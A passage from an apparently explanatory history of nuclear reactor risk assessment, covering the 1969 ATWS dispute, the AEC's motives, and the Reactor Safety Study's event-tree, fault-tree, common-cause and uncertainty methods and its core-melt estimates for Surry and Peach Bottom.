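| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

With a slope of −1, frequency times release is the same in every row, so a designer gains nothing by trading many small accidents for one large one. A slope of −3/2 requires an accident ten times as large to be about 32 times as rare.

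The engineer also recalls that applying the limit required analyzing the whole plant and setting a reliability target for each safety system. According to the comment, most of those targets came from accidents milder and more frequent than the maximum credible accident. Suppose a designer will accept an uncooled core once in a million years from any one cause. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the emergency cooling can fail no more than once in 100 breaks. But if the normal water supply fails once a year, its backup can fail no more than once in a million demands. The milder event requires a backup 10,000 times as reliable, a requirement that an analyst who studied only the pipe break would miss.

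Farmer's limit applies to each accident separately, so an analyst can divide an accident into ten narrower ones, each a tenth as frequent, and bring all ten below the limit without changing the plant. Kaplan and Garrick's later risk curve prevents this by adding the frequencies together. Both methods need believable frequencies, and a dispute in the United States soon showed how widely experts could disagree about a single frequency.

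### How often would a shutdown fail?

Designers expect some disturbances during a plant's life, such as a failure of the pumps that supply water for making steam. Engineers call these anticipated transients. The reactor responds with a scram, the rapid insertion of its control rods. If the rods do not go in, the event is called an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), and the core keeps producing power that the plant may be unable to carry away.

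In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee, warned that an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) was much more likely than people thought. According to Wellock, Epler estimated that a plant had about one anticipated transient a year and that a scram failed about once in 1,000 demands. Together these rates give one ATWS per 1,000 reactor-years, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one a year, though not every one would melt a core. Epler connected the problem to the China syndrome. Because the industry had not tried to contain a melted core, he argued, the shutdown system was the public's only protection.

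All four American reactor manufacturers held that an ATWS was not credible. GE put its probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Epler's failure rate was about 400 billion times higher. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

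Common-cause failure explains the gap. Imagine a shutdown system with five separate channels, any one of which can stop the reactor, and suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability

(10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵,

which is close to GE's number. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all five. The system then fails about once in 100,000 demands, ten billion times as often.

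Epler's estimate included shared causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to all the parts. Such a defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. To defend its figure, GE would have had to show that the combined probability of all shared causes was below one in 400 trillion, which testing individual relays could not show. Epler's figure was uncertain too, as the hundredfold spread among the other experts' estimates indicates, but any figure in that range made ATWS a practical problem.

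A shutdown system could meet the single-failure criterion and still fail completely from a shared defect. The AEC's staff therefore set an informal goal that a major accident of any kind should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and each scenario, such as an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), no more than 10⁻⁷. Confirming the lower figure with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would require 1,000 reactors to run for 30,000 years without an ATWS.

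The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how the AEC investigated the ways a scram could fail and the consequences if it did. The work was slow. An Advisory Committee letter of May 1972, in the NRC's files, mentions twelve subcommittee meetings since Epler's warning. In September 1973 the AEC set out a policy in its report WASH-1270. According to a later committee letter in the same files, the policy called for design changes to make the shutdown system significantly more reliable in plants whose owners applied after October 1, 1976. Regulators settled the question in 1984, when they issued a rule.

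### Acceptable risk and Class 9 accidents

A probability would also have let the AEC compare reactors with other dangers. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed such comparisons in 1969. He used records of accidents and disease, along with insurance figures for the value of a life, to estimate what risks people had accepted from various technologies in return for their benefits. By his calculation, nuclear power was safer than almost any of them. He recommended the approach to regulators as a rough answer to "How safe is safe enough?" He also argued that nuclear experts had frightened the public by being too cautious.

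Starr compared risks known from thousands of deaths with the risk of reactor accidents, of which there was almost no experience. He and Weinberg said publicly that a serious reactor accident was about as likely as an airliner crashing into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game. Airline records could support an estimate for the crash, but there were no comparable records for reactor accidents. Researchers later found that people's views of risk also depended on how much they trusted the experts, so even a sound estimate might not have persuaded them.

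The AEC soon had a more pressing, legal reason to find a probability. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in January 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC's environmental statements left out Class 9 accidents, its gravest category, which were beyond the design basis. The AEC judged their probability to be 10⁻⁸, too low to be credible. That was a tenth of the staff's goal for a single scenario and 100,000 times lower than Epler's estimate for failed shutdowns, although only some failed shutdowns would have become Class 9 accidents.

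In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards, nuclear and nonnuclear, in its environmental statements. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then pressed the AEC to offer more than judgment as grounds for excluding Class 9 accidents. In March 1973 officials of the President's Council on Environmental Quality told the AEC that if it was calling these accidents incredible, it should explain why. The AEC also learned that the EPA was preparing its own study of risk, with a Farmer curve as a proposed safety standard.

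### The method's faults and the AEC's motives

The design-basis method had technical faults that mattered regardless of opposition to nuclear power. It did not follow accidents through several independent failures, and it gave little attention to small events that could grow into serious accidents. GE argued in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked such events. GE had a commercial interest in lighter containment requirements, but an accident in October 1966 supported its point. Two pieces of zirconium came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Designers had installed the pieces as protection, to spread out molten fuel after a loss of coolant.

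Human error was hard to fit into the method too. Critics faulted the Fermi plant's owner for leaving the zirconium pieces off the construction drawings and for reacting too slowly to early signs of trouble. A reviewer who removes one pump from a diagram learns nothing about either mistake. The method also couldn't rank accidents. A design passed or failed for each one on the list, so the AEC couldn't tell whether the owner's next dollar would do more good spent on large pipes, small valves or training.

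These faults did not prove that probabilities would do better. Hanauer, who had rejected GE's estimate, doubted that analysts could find every way a plant might fail, that their models matched actual failures, or that they had enough data on failure rates. In March 1972 he met Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the AEC wanted to lead a new study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Hanauer still wanted to try, because another study of consequences alone would repeat WASH-740.

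The AEC's leaders had political reasons for pursuing a new study. Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, had asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The agency refused but promised a new study, which it first planned as a job for a few employees with about $200,000. The project stalled until late 1971, when the Joint Committee, which was losing influence to other committees, pressed for it. Rasmussen's study eventually occupied nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, added a section comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and other everyday risks. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the study from day to day, instead thought risk assessment could help regulators with problems such as ATWS.

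Ramey resisted any study of consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities, because he remembered what had happened in 1965. His position weakened when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the old update and the AEC's leaders decided they would have to release it. WISE International, an antinuclear organization, credits the update's release in 1973 to a Freedom of Information Act request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Because an estimate of 45,000 deaths was about to become public, a study that included probabilities looked more useful to the agency.

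At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and estimated that the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, would occur once in 10 billion years. Ramey agreed to let the full study proceed. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the estimate as more judgment than method. The AEC had also taken a figure of one in a million from its poll of experts in 1957.

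## How the Reactor Safety Study calculated risk, 1972 to 1975

The AEC did not expect precision from the study it commissioned. Its statement of objectives, dated August 4, 1972, asked Rasmussen's group for "some meaningful conclusions" about accident risk and conceded that existing knowledge probably would not allow a complete analysis of the least likely accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version of WASH-1400, explains this caution by noting that engineers who had applied reliability methods to complex systems had usually calculated failure probabilities so small that they contradicted common experience. GE's figure of one in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown was an example.

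### The team and its two plants

Rasmussen directed the study as a part-time consultant, and Levine managed the staff at AEC headquarters. Only about 10 of the participants were AEC employees, most of them safety specialists on loan from the regulatory staff. The others came from national laboratories, private laboratories and universities. The study took about 70 person-years and four million dollars. Aerojet Nuclear Company collected failure data and helped build the accident models, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory worked on weather, and Brookhaven, which had produced WASH-740, contributed to the work on health effects. The final report calls the group's assessment independent. Rasmussen came from outside the AEC, but the AEC sponsored and housed the study and supplied some of its key staff.

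The group analyzed two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia was a pressurized-water reactor that could generate 788 megawatts of electricity. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania was a 1,065-megawatt boiling-water reactor, the other common American type, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes directly to the turbine. The group picked them because each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating.

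The analysts then applied the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980. They argued that this would overstate the risk because Surry and Peach Bottom, the 24th and 34th large plants to start up, had designs dating from 1966. The AEC had tightened its requirements considerably by 1971, when design work began on the 100th plant. But even a newer plant may have a weakness that neither Surry nor Peach Bottom had if its pipes and power supplies are arranged differently. The analysts acknowledged that differences between plants made this a fair concern and left it to later work. They advised against extending their results beyond 100 reactors or about five years.

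### Finding the initiating events

GE's statisticians had failed in the 1950s partly because they could not think of every way a disaster could happen. Rasmussen's group tried to shorten the search by starting from the radioactive material. They located every significant source of radioactivity in the plant, including the pool that holds used fuel, and concluded that only melting of the fuel in the core could release a very large amount. Fuel melts if it loses its cooling or produces more heat than the cooling can remove. Any accident that could release that much radioactivity therefore had to begin with either a loss-of-coolant accident or a transient, meaning any other disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down.

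The analysts used this reasoning to support their claim that their list was complete. They admitted that nobody could prove it, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident large enough to change the total. The reasoning is strong about the physics, since a third way to melt the fuel is hard to imagine. It gives less assurance about how a plant gets into that condition, because a great many combinations of broken equipment and human mistakes can stop the cooling.

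The Reactor Safety Study divided loss-of-coolant accidents by size, because a small leak and a large rupture require different equipment. It treated a rupture of the reactor vessel and a leak from the high-pressure cooling circuit into a connected system as separate cases. It also separately analyzed earthquakes, tornadoes, floods, aircraft crashes and fragments from a broken turbine. The group left sabotage out of the calculation because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it.

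Commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. By the calculation that Planning Research Corporation had used in 1965, that record could show with 95 percent confidence only that meltdowns happened less than once in about 67 reactor-years. The group therefore used the available failure records to estimate how often smaller initiating events, such as pipe breaks, happened, and then calculated the chance that one of them would lead to a meltdown.

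### Event trees

An event tree is a diagram that starts with one initiating event and branches wherever a safety function can work or fail. Each path through the diagram is an accident sequence. Rasmussen's group had planned to rely on another kind of diagram, the fault tree, but soon found it poorly suited to accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. The analysts adapted event trees from similar diagrams that business managers used to follow the possible results of a decision.

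The main report illustrates the method with a large pipe break. The analyst lists what could change the course of the accident, in order of time: electric power, the ECCS, the systems that remove radioactive material from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. With two outcomes for each, there are

2⁴ = 16 sequences.

Many of these sequences are impossible. If the electric power fails, none of the other systems can run, so a sequence in which the power fails and the pumps work cannot happen. Replacing the eight sequences that follow a power failure with a single one leaves nine. In a real tree, the analyst needs detailed knowledge of the plant to see which branches to remove.

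The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. For a pipe break in which the power works but the ECCS fails,

frequency = f(break) × P(power works) × P(ECCS fails, given the break and working power).

Because safety systems usually work, analysts commonly treat the probability of success as 1. The last term is conditional because a pump, for example, may be more likely to fail after a rupture that fills the building with steam than after a small leak. The group therefore allowed the same system to have different failure probabilities in different sequences.

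Each branch allowed only success or failure. When the analysts could not calculate how well a partly working system would cool the core, they counted it as failed. They also assumed that a core either melted completely or did not melt at all. Such pessimistic assumptions can distort the ranking of accidents, so the analysts revisited the sequences that contributed most to the risk and tried to remove unjustified assumptions. They did not do this for the many sequences whose contribution was negligible even with the pessimistic assumptions.

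### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

An event tree shows that a failed cooling system matters but does not estimate how often it fails. For most systems the group estimated this with a fault tree, which starts from the system's failure and works backward to its possible causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program, according to Wellock. NASA adopted it in the same decade. Bartel writes that NASA began to back away from fault trees, whose numbers carried large uncertainties, at about the time the nuclear industry was taking them up. Opponents of nuclear power cited NASA's move away from fault trees as an argument against the method, which the study's summary credited to NASA and the Department of Defense.

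The study's introductory example is a loss of electric power to the safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run its motors and direct current to run the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either is enough, so the analyst connects the two failures to the top of the tree with an OR gate. If each has a probability of 0.001, the top event has a probability of very nearly

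0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. The supply is lost only if both fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree until records exist for every remaining fault, such as a stuck valve or a switch that a worker left in the wrong position. This let the group estimate the failure probability of a system that had never failed as a whole.

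A finished tree may contain hundreds of faults, and analysts reduce it to a list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of faults that together make the system fail. It is minimal if the system would survive with any one of those faults repaired. Let D be a loss of direct current, G a loss of the grid, and E₁ and E₂ the failures of two diesel generators. In the notation of Boolean algebra, where a plus sign means "or" and a multiplication sign means "and",

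power fails = D + (G × E₁ × E₂).

The minimal cut sets are {D} and {G, E₁, E₂}. The pair {D, G} also causes a failure, but it isn't minimal because D alone is enough. If all the faults are rare, the system's failure probability is close to the sum of the probabilities of its minimal cut sets.

In fault-tree terms, a system that meets the older deterministic single-failure criterion has no minimal cut set consisting of a single equipment failure. The list of cut sets also includes human errors and, unlike the criterion, ranks larger combinations of failures by probability.

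### Joining the two trees

Wellock considers the joining of fault trees and event trees into one method the study's key innovation. A fault tree starts from a failure that somebody has already defined. It cannot easily show that one pump is needed in the first minute and another an hour later, or that the same failure is harmless after one event and disastrous after another. Event trees handle order and circumstance well, but their branches need probabilities, and whole safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to get those from records. In the study, the event tree defined each system failure that mattered, and a fault tree provided its probability. When "failure" meant different things in different sequences, the analysts sometimes drew a new version of the fault tree.

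The combination also reveals equipment that two systems share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooling system A fails if its pump fails or if a certain battery is dead, and that system B has its own pump but uses the same battery. Each pump fails once in 100 demands and the battery once in 1,000. Each system then fails about 1.1 times in 100 demands, and an analyst who simply multiplies the two results gets a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ that both fail. But the combined fault trees give

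A and B both fail = (pump A × pump B) + battery,

which has a probability of 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻³. The simple product is too low by a factor of nine. Nobody has to estimate a common-cause failure here, because the shared battery appears by name in both trees. The method cannot find a shared cause that the analyst never drew, such as a manufacturing defect in both pumps.

### Failure data and human error

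The basic faults at the bottom of the trees needed numbers. In the study's appendix on failure data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes two main inputs, the rate at which each component fails and the time needed to repair it. A valve that stands idle until an emergency may break without anyone noticing until the next test. If it fails at a constant rate λ per hour and workers test it every T hours, the average probability that it is broken when needed is about

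λT / 2.

A valve that fails once in 100,000 hours and is tested every 720 hours, about once a month, will be broken 0.36 percent of the times it is needed. Testing it every three months raises that to about 1.1 percent. If workers disconnect a pump for seven hours of maintenance a month, it is unavailable for another 1 percent of the time. Testing more often finds hidden faults sooner but also gives workers more chances to leave something disconnected.

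Nuclear plants had produced few records, so the group drew on many sources for components of the same types and checked some of the figures against the available nuclear data. Critics of such work often complained that failure rates were too imprecise, but the group replied that a risk assessment needs less precision than ordinary reliability work. An engineer choosing between two similar pumps needs errors smaller than a factor of three, whereas an estimate of a very small accident probability can be useful even if it is off by a factor of ten or more. A regulator may only need to know that an accident's true frequency is between one in a million and one in ten million years. Estimates this imprecise are less helpful for deciding which of two accidents to prevent first. The group warned in the appendix that the data might not be accurate enough for general reliability studies.

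The group also assigned probabilities to mistakes by operators and maintenance workers, depending on the task and the circumstances. The analysts assumed that operators would almost certainly respond wrongly in the first minute after a large LOCA, and that the chance of error would fall to about one in ten after half an hour. These numbers relied more on judgment than the failure rates of valves did, because nobody could observe crews handling hundreds of real accidents. Human errors are also often connected. If one technician adjusts two instruments to the same wrong setting, the analyst cannot calculate the chance of both errors by multiplying their individual probabilities.

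### Uncertainty

Instead of giving each failure rate a single value, the analysts gave it a range and treated the rate itself as uncertain. They used the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the familiar bell curve. A value three times too high is then as likely as a value three times too low, which suits data that differ by factors and can never be negative. Given a lower and an upper bound that leave out 5 percent of the probability at each end,

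median = √(lower bound × upper bound).

If an analyst believes that a pump fails to start between 3 times in 10,000 demands and 3 times in 1,000, the median is about 1 in 1,000. Each bound differs from the median by a factor of about three, which analysts call the error factor.

Hundreds of uncertain inputs are hard to combine by hand, so the group used a computer to do Monte Carlo sampling. The program picks a random value for each failure rate from its range, calculates the system's failure probability, and stores the result. It repeats this many times. If it runs 1,000 trials and sorts the results, the 500th is close to the median, and the 50th and 950th mark the range that contains the middle 90 percent.

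The spread of the result depends on how the program picks the values. Suppose two identical pumps each have a median failure probability of 10⁻² and an error factor of 3. If the program picks the two values separately, a high value for one pump is often paired with a low value for the other, and the probability that both fail has an error factor of about 4.7. But if the pumps come from the same factory and the uncertainty concerns the whole model line, the program should use one value for both, which gives an error factor of 9. The median is 10⁻⁴ in either case, so an analyst who looks only at the median will not notice the difference.

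The median of a lognormal distribution is also lower than its average, because a few very high values raise the average. The average is about 1.25 times the median when the error factor is 3, and about 2.7 times when it is 10. In a later reassessment of Surry and Peach Bottom, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the 1975 study had presented its results as medians. Readers who took those figures for long-run averages would have thought the estimated risk was lower than it was.

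### A small leak worked through

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A small LOCA occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years. The plant has two injection trains, each consisting of a pump with its valves and power supply, and either train can keep the core covered. Each train fails once in 100 demands. When the water tank runs low, an operator must also reset some valves so that the pumps draw water from the containment floor. The operator fails to do this 3 times in 1,000. The minimal cut sets are {train A, train B} and {operator error}.

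If the trains fail independently, both fail with a probability of 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. Then

frequency of core damage = 10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 3 × 10⁻³) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

The operator accounts for about 97 percent of the total. But the calculation assumes that nothing can disable both trains at once, the same assumption that made GE's estimate of failed shutdowns so low.

The Reactor Safety Study called common-cause failures "common mode failures" and considered them its most uncertain subject. At first, there seemed to be too many possible interactions among components to examine. The group used the trees to identify which interactions could matter, and engineering analysis to examine those that remained. It used a bounding technique for suspected connections that it could not model directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published this work as Appendix IV, *Common Mode Failures: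 Bounding Techniques and Special Techniques*.

The technique begins with two extremes. If the trains are completely independent, both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If they are so closely connected that one never fails without the other, both fail as often as a single train does, with a probability of 10⁻². The truth should lie between these bounds, and the analyst takes their geometric mean:

√(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻³.

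This is the median of a lognormal distribution whose lower and upper bounds are the two extremes. Using it in the example gives

10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 3 × 10⁻³) = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

The probability that both trains fail has risen tenfold, but the total has risen by less than a third because operator error still accounts for most of it. The plant's owner can use the same calculation to choose between improvements. Training that halves the probability of operator error lowers the frequency to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, while making each train ten times as reliable lowers it only to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

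Now suppose that a large LOCA occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and requires equipment and an operator with the same failure probabilities.

| Treatment of the two trains | Small LOCA, 10⁻³ per reactor-year | Large LOCA, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Geometric mean | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

If both accidents melt the core and the containment behaves in the same way, the small leak carries ten times the risk of the large break because it happens ten times as often. For the large break to damage the core equally often, the response to it would have to fail 4 times in 100 instead of 4 times in 1,000. A large break could leave the operator so little time that the chance of error was 10 percent. The large LOCA would then damage the core about once in 100,000 reactor-years and be the greater danger. Designers therefore make the early response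 to a large break automatic. The AEC's rules and hearings had concentrated on the largest pipe and had not established which break was most likely to melt a core.

### The bounding technique and the beta factor

The geometric mean corrected the worst error of earlier estimates at a time when few records of shared failures existed. The group offered some evidence that its overall treatment worked, since its estimates for whole systems closely matched experience where there was any. These estimates were an advance on earlier calculations, which had disagreed with the record by many powers of ten. The match was weaker evidence that the treatment worked for combinations of failures that had never occurred.

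The technique's weakness is that it uses no information about shared causes. It gives the same result for two pumps in the same room with the same maintenance crew as for two pumps of different makes in separate buildings, provided the pumps' individual failure rates are the same. The result also depends on the number of trains in a way that is hard to defend.

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a different approach, now called the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that are its own and those that strike every similar component at once. If q is the total failure probability of one train and β is the share of its failures that are common to all, then the probability that n trains all fail is about

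βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

An analyst can estimate β from records by counting how many of a pump's failures had a cause that also disabled its partner. In the earlier fuel-oil example, one diesel generator failure in twenty was common to both generators, so β was 0.05. The table compares the two methods for trains that each fail once in 100 demands, assuming a β of 0.1.

| Number of trains | All fail, if independent | Geometric mean | Beta factor, β = 0.1 |
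|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

With two trains the methods nearly agree, and the small-LOCA example again comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. With more trains the results differ, because each extra train makes the system ten times safer under the bounding technique, while a third train adds almost no safety under the beta-factor model, as in the fuel-oil example.

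Even the agreement for two trains depends on the numbers in the example. The geometric mean of q² and q is q^1.5, which is equivalent to assuming that β is about √q. This is 0.1 for a train that fails once in 100 demands and 0.01 for one that fails once in 10,000. So the technique assumes that shared causes account for a smaller fraction of failures in more reliable equipment. There is little reason to expect this, because engineers often improve a component by removing its individual defects, which may leave shared causes as a larger fraction of the remaining failures.

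The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables all the trains, so it overstates the danger when some causes would disable only two out of four. Analysts later developed models with more parameters. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) gave them a common framework, with worked examples. One successor, the alpha-factor model, uses ratios taken from failure records. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, call it one of the most widely adopted models, and an NRC database of common-cause failures supports it.

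### From a melted core to people outside

Once the group had the frequency of each core-melt sequence, it used a second kind of event tree and calculations of how molten fuel behaves to estimate how the containment would fail. The analysts concluded that a melted core would eventually breach the containment. Most often it would melt through the floor, and the soil would trap nearly all of the radioactive material that was not gas. Less often, high pressure or flying fragments would break the building above ground and release much more into the air. A later failure would release less, because water sprays, filters and natural settling would remove material from the air as long as the building held.

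The analysts sorted thousands of sequences into release categories, nine for the pressurized-water reactor and five for the boiling-water reactor, because calculating the health effects of each sequence would have taken too long. The sequences in a category released similar amounts and types of radioactive material. The frequency of a category was the sum of the frequencies of its sequences, and a few sequences usually accounted for most of it.

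The next model followed the material through the air. In the standard description of a plume released near the ground, the concentration along its center is

C = Q / (π × u × σ_y × σ_z),

where Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and σ_y and σ_z measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upward. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration, and so does doubling the plume's width. Rain can wash radioactive particles out of the air and leave a dangerous patch on the ground. The group took weather records from many reactor sites and population figures from the census. It estimated how quickly people would leave from evacuations after accidents and disasters that did not involve reactors. Whether people would behave in the same way when they feared radiation was uncertain.

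The computer worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. A release in bad weather near a large population could do 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as the same release in ordinary conditions, but such combinations were rarer by roughly the same factors. WASH-740 and its update had described only these bad combinations. For every combination, the model estimated deaths within about a year, illnesses needing medical care, later cancers, thyroid disease and genetic effects. It also estimated the cost of moving and housing people, cleaning up land and losing the use of buildings and farms.

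The small-LOCA example can be carried through these steps with more invented numbers. Core damage occurs 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per reactor-year. Suppose that the containment breaks early in one meltdown out of 100, that the wind blows toward a town 10 percent of the time, and that it rains there 5 percent of the time regardless of the wind. The frequency of all these together is

4 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year,

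or once in 50 million years for 100 reactors. Each factor makes the worst case look more remote, and each depends on a judgment about whether it is independent of the others. If the storm that brings the rain also cuts the plant's power, the accident and the bad weather are more likely to come together, and the product is too small. The group added up all the combinations to obtain curves showing how often accidents would cause at least 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths.

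## What the Reactor Safety Study found

Rasmussen's group concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the chance of a melt at any of them would be about one in 200 each year. It also concluded that most of these accidents would begin with small leaks or ordinary shutdowns, and that few would kill anyone within a year of the accident.

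### How often a core would melt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final report in October 1975. A table in the report lists a median frequency for each release category, with 5 percent and 95 percent bounds, and a total for the categories in which the core melts.

| Plant | Core melts per reactor-year, median | Lower to upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Surry (pressurized water) | 6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 17,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
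| Peach Bottom (boiling water) | 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 34,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Adding the bounds this way assumes that the category estimates are all too high or all too low. If their errors partly cancel, the true ranges are narrower.

The first 100 reactors included about twice as many pressurized-water as boiling-water plants. Weighting the two medians accordingly gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, the published figure of one in 20,000. According to Wellock, the August 1974 draft gave one in 17,000. The two published figures differ by less than 20 percent, which is very small compared with the ranges in the table. Surry's own total in the final report is also about one in 17,000, so that number may refer to either the draft's estimate or Surry's total.

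Both figures were far higher than the one in a million that nuclear experts had long quoted for a meltdown. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one chance in 10,000 of a meltdown each year, 50 times lower than the group's result. Wellock writes that the results were a revelation even to Rasmussen. But Rasmussen's rough estimate of May 1973 had been for a meltdown with serious health consequences, and one in a million was not too low for that narrower event. The final report put the frequency of an accident with ten or more early deaths at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. His estimate for the worst case, 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years, was too optimistic, since the final report put the frequency of an accident that size between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, at least ten times higher.

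The group compared its result with the record of commercial and military power reactors, which had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. That record suggested a rate below about 10⁻³ per reactor-year. This limit was only 20 times the calculated 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the group thought the true frequency was unlikely to be much higher than its estimate. The comparison rules out a gross error, but most of those years came from military reactors, which differ from commercial plants in size and design.

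### The accidents that melted the core at Surry

The next table ranks the ways an accident could start at Surry. Leak sizes are the diameter of an equivalent round hole.

| Start of the accident | Starts per reactor-year | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of ½ to 2 inches | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transient | About 10 | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Leak of 2 to 6 inches | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
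| Valve failures that open a path past the containment | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Break larger than 6 inches | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The last column adds up to slightly less than Surry's total of 6 × 10⁻⁵, partly because the group added a tenth of each release category's frequency to its neighbors to allow for errors in the calculated size of the release.

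Small leaks caused about half of the predicted core melts, and large breaks caused about one in twenty. Dividing the last column by the middle one gives a core melt in about 2 percent of small leaks and 3 percent of large breaks, so the emergency systems handled the two about equally well. The smallest leaks ranked first because they were ten times as frequent as large breaks.

Operators accounted for much of the risk from leaks because they had to switch the pumps to water from the containment floor. The Reactor Safety Study attributed most failures of this step after a large break to human error. It estimated that after the smallest leaks, failure of the same step would melt the core 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per reactor-year, twice the core-melt frequency from all large breaks combined.

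The most important transient was a loss of power from the grid, which happened about once in five years. Surry could still remove decay heat with its auxiliary feedwater system, a set of pumps that supply the steam side of the plant. The group estimated that this system would fail 1.5 times in 10,000 such events, and that operators would fail to restore grid power within an hour one time in five. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

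0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

The feedwater system was nearly four times as likely to fail without grid power as with it. Surry's two reactors shared a "swing" diesel generator, which could supply only one of them at a time, so the other lost power to part of its feedwater system. In about half of these accidents, power would also return too late to run the sprays and coolers that protect the containment. A complete loss of power could therefore both melt the core and disable the equipment that limited the release.

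The valve failures in the table were rare but especially harmful. The reactor's cooling circuit ran at 2,250 pounds per square inch, and two check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, separated it from injection pipes designed for 600. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing. If the second then ruptured, the high pressure would break the injection pipes outside the containment, destroying part of the emergency cooling and giving radioactive material a direct path to the air. The group calculated that a separate monthly test of the valves would make this accident about 20 times rarer.

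*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), by a review panel that the NRC appointed in 1977, called this fault the main contributor to core melt in pressurized-water reactors. By the Reactor Safety Study's figures, it caused less than a tenth of Surry's core melts. But it was the main contributor to large releases, because it caused about half of the releases in the second category, in which some 70 percent of the core's iodine escaped.

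### Peach Bottom and shared causes

Almost all the risk at Peach Bottom came from transients. Its emergency cooling systems were more dependable as a group, and leaks of every size contributed very little. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the plant would shut down about ten times a year and that its systems for removing decay heat would fail after 1.6 in a million shutdowns, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. Failure to stop the fission reaction after a transient, the ATWS problem that Epler had raised in 1969, contributed another 10⁻⁵.

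The group estimated the probability of a failed shutdown at Peach Bottom at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. This was about 800 times lower than Epler's estimate and 500 million times higher than GE's. At Surry the shutdown system was less reliable, with 4 failures in 100,000 demands, but the plant had other protection, and such failures added little to its risk.

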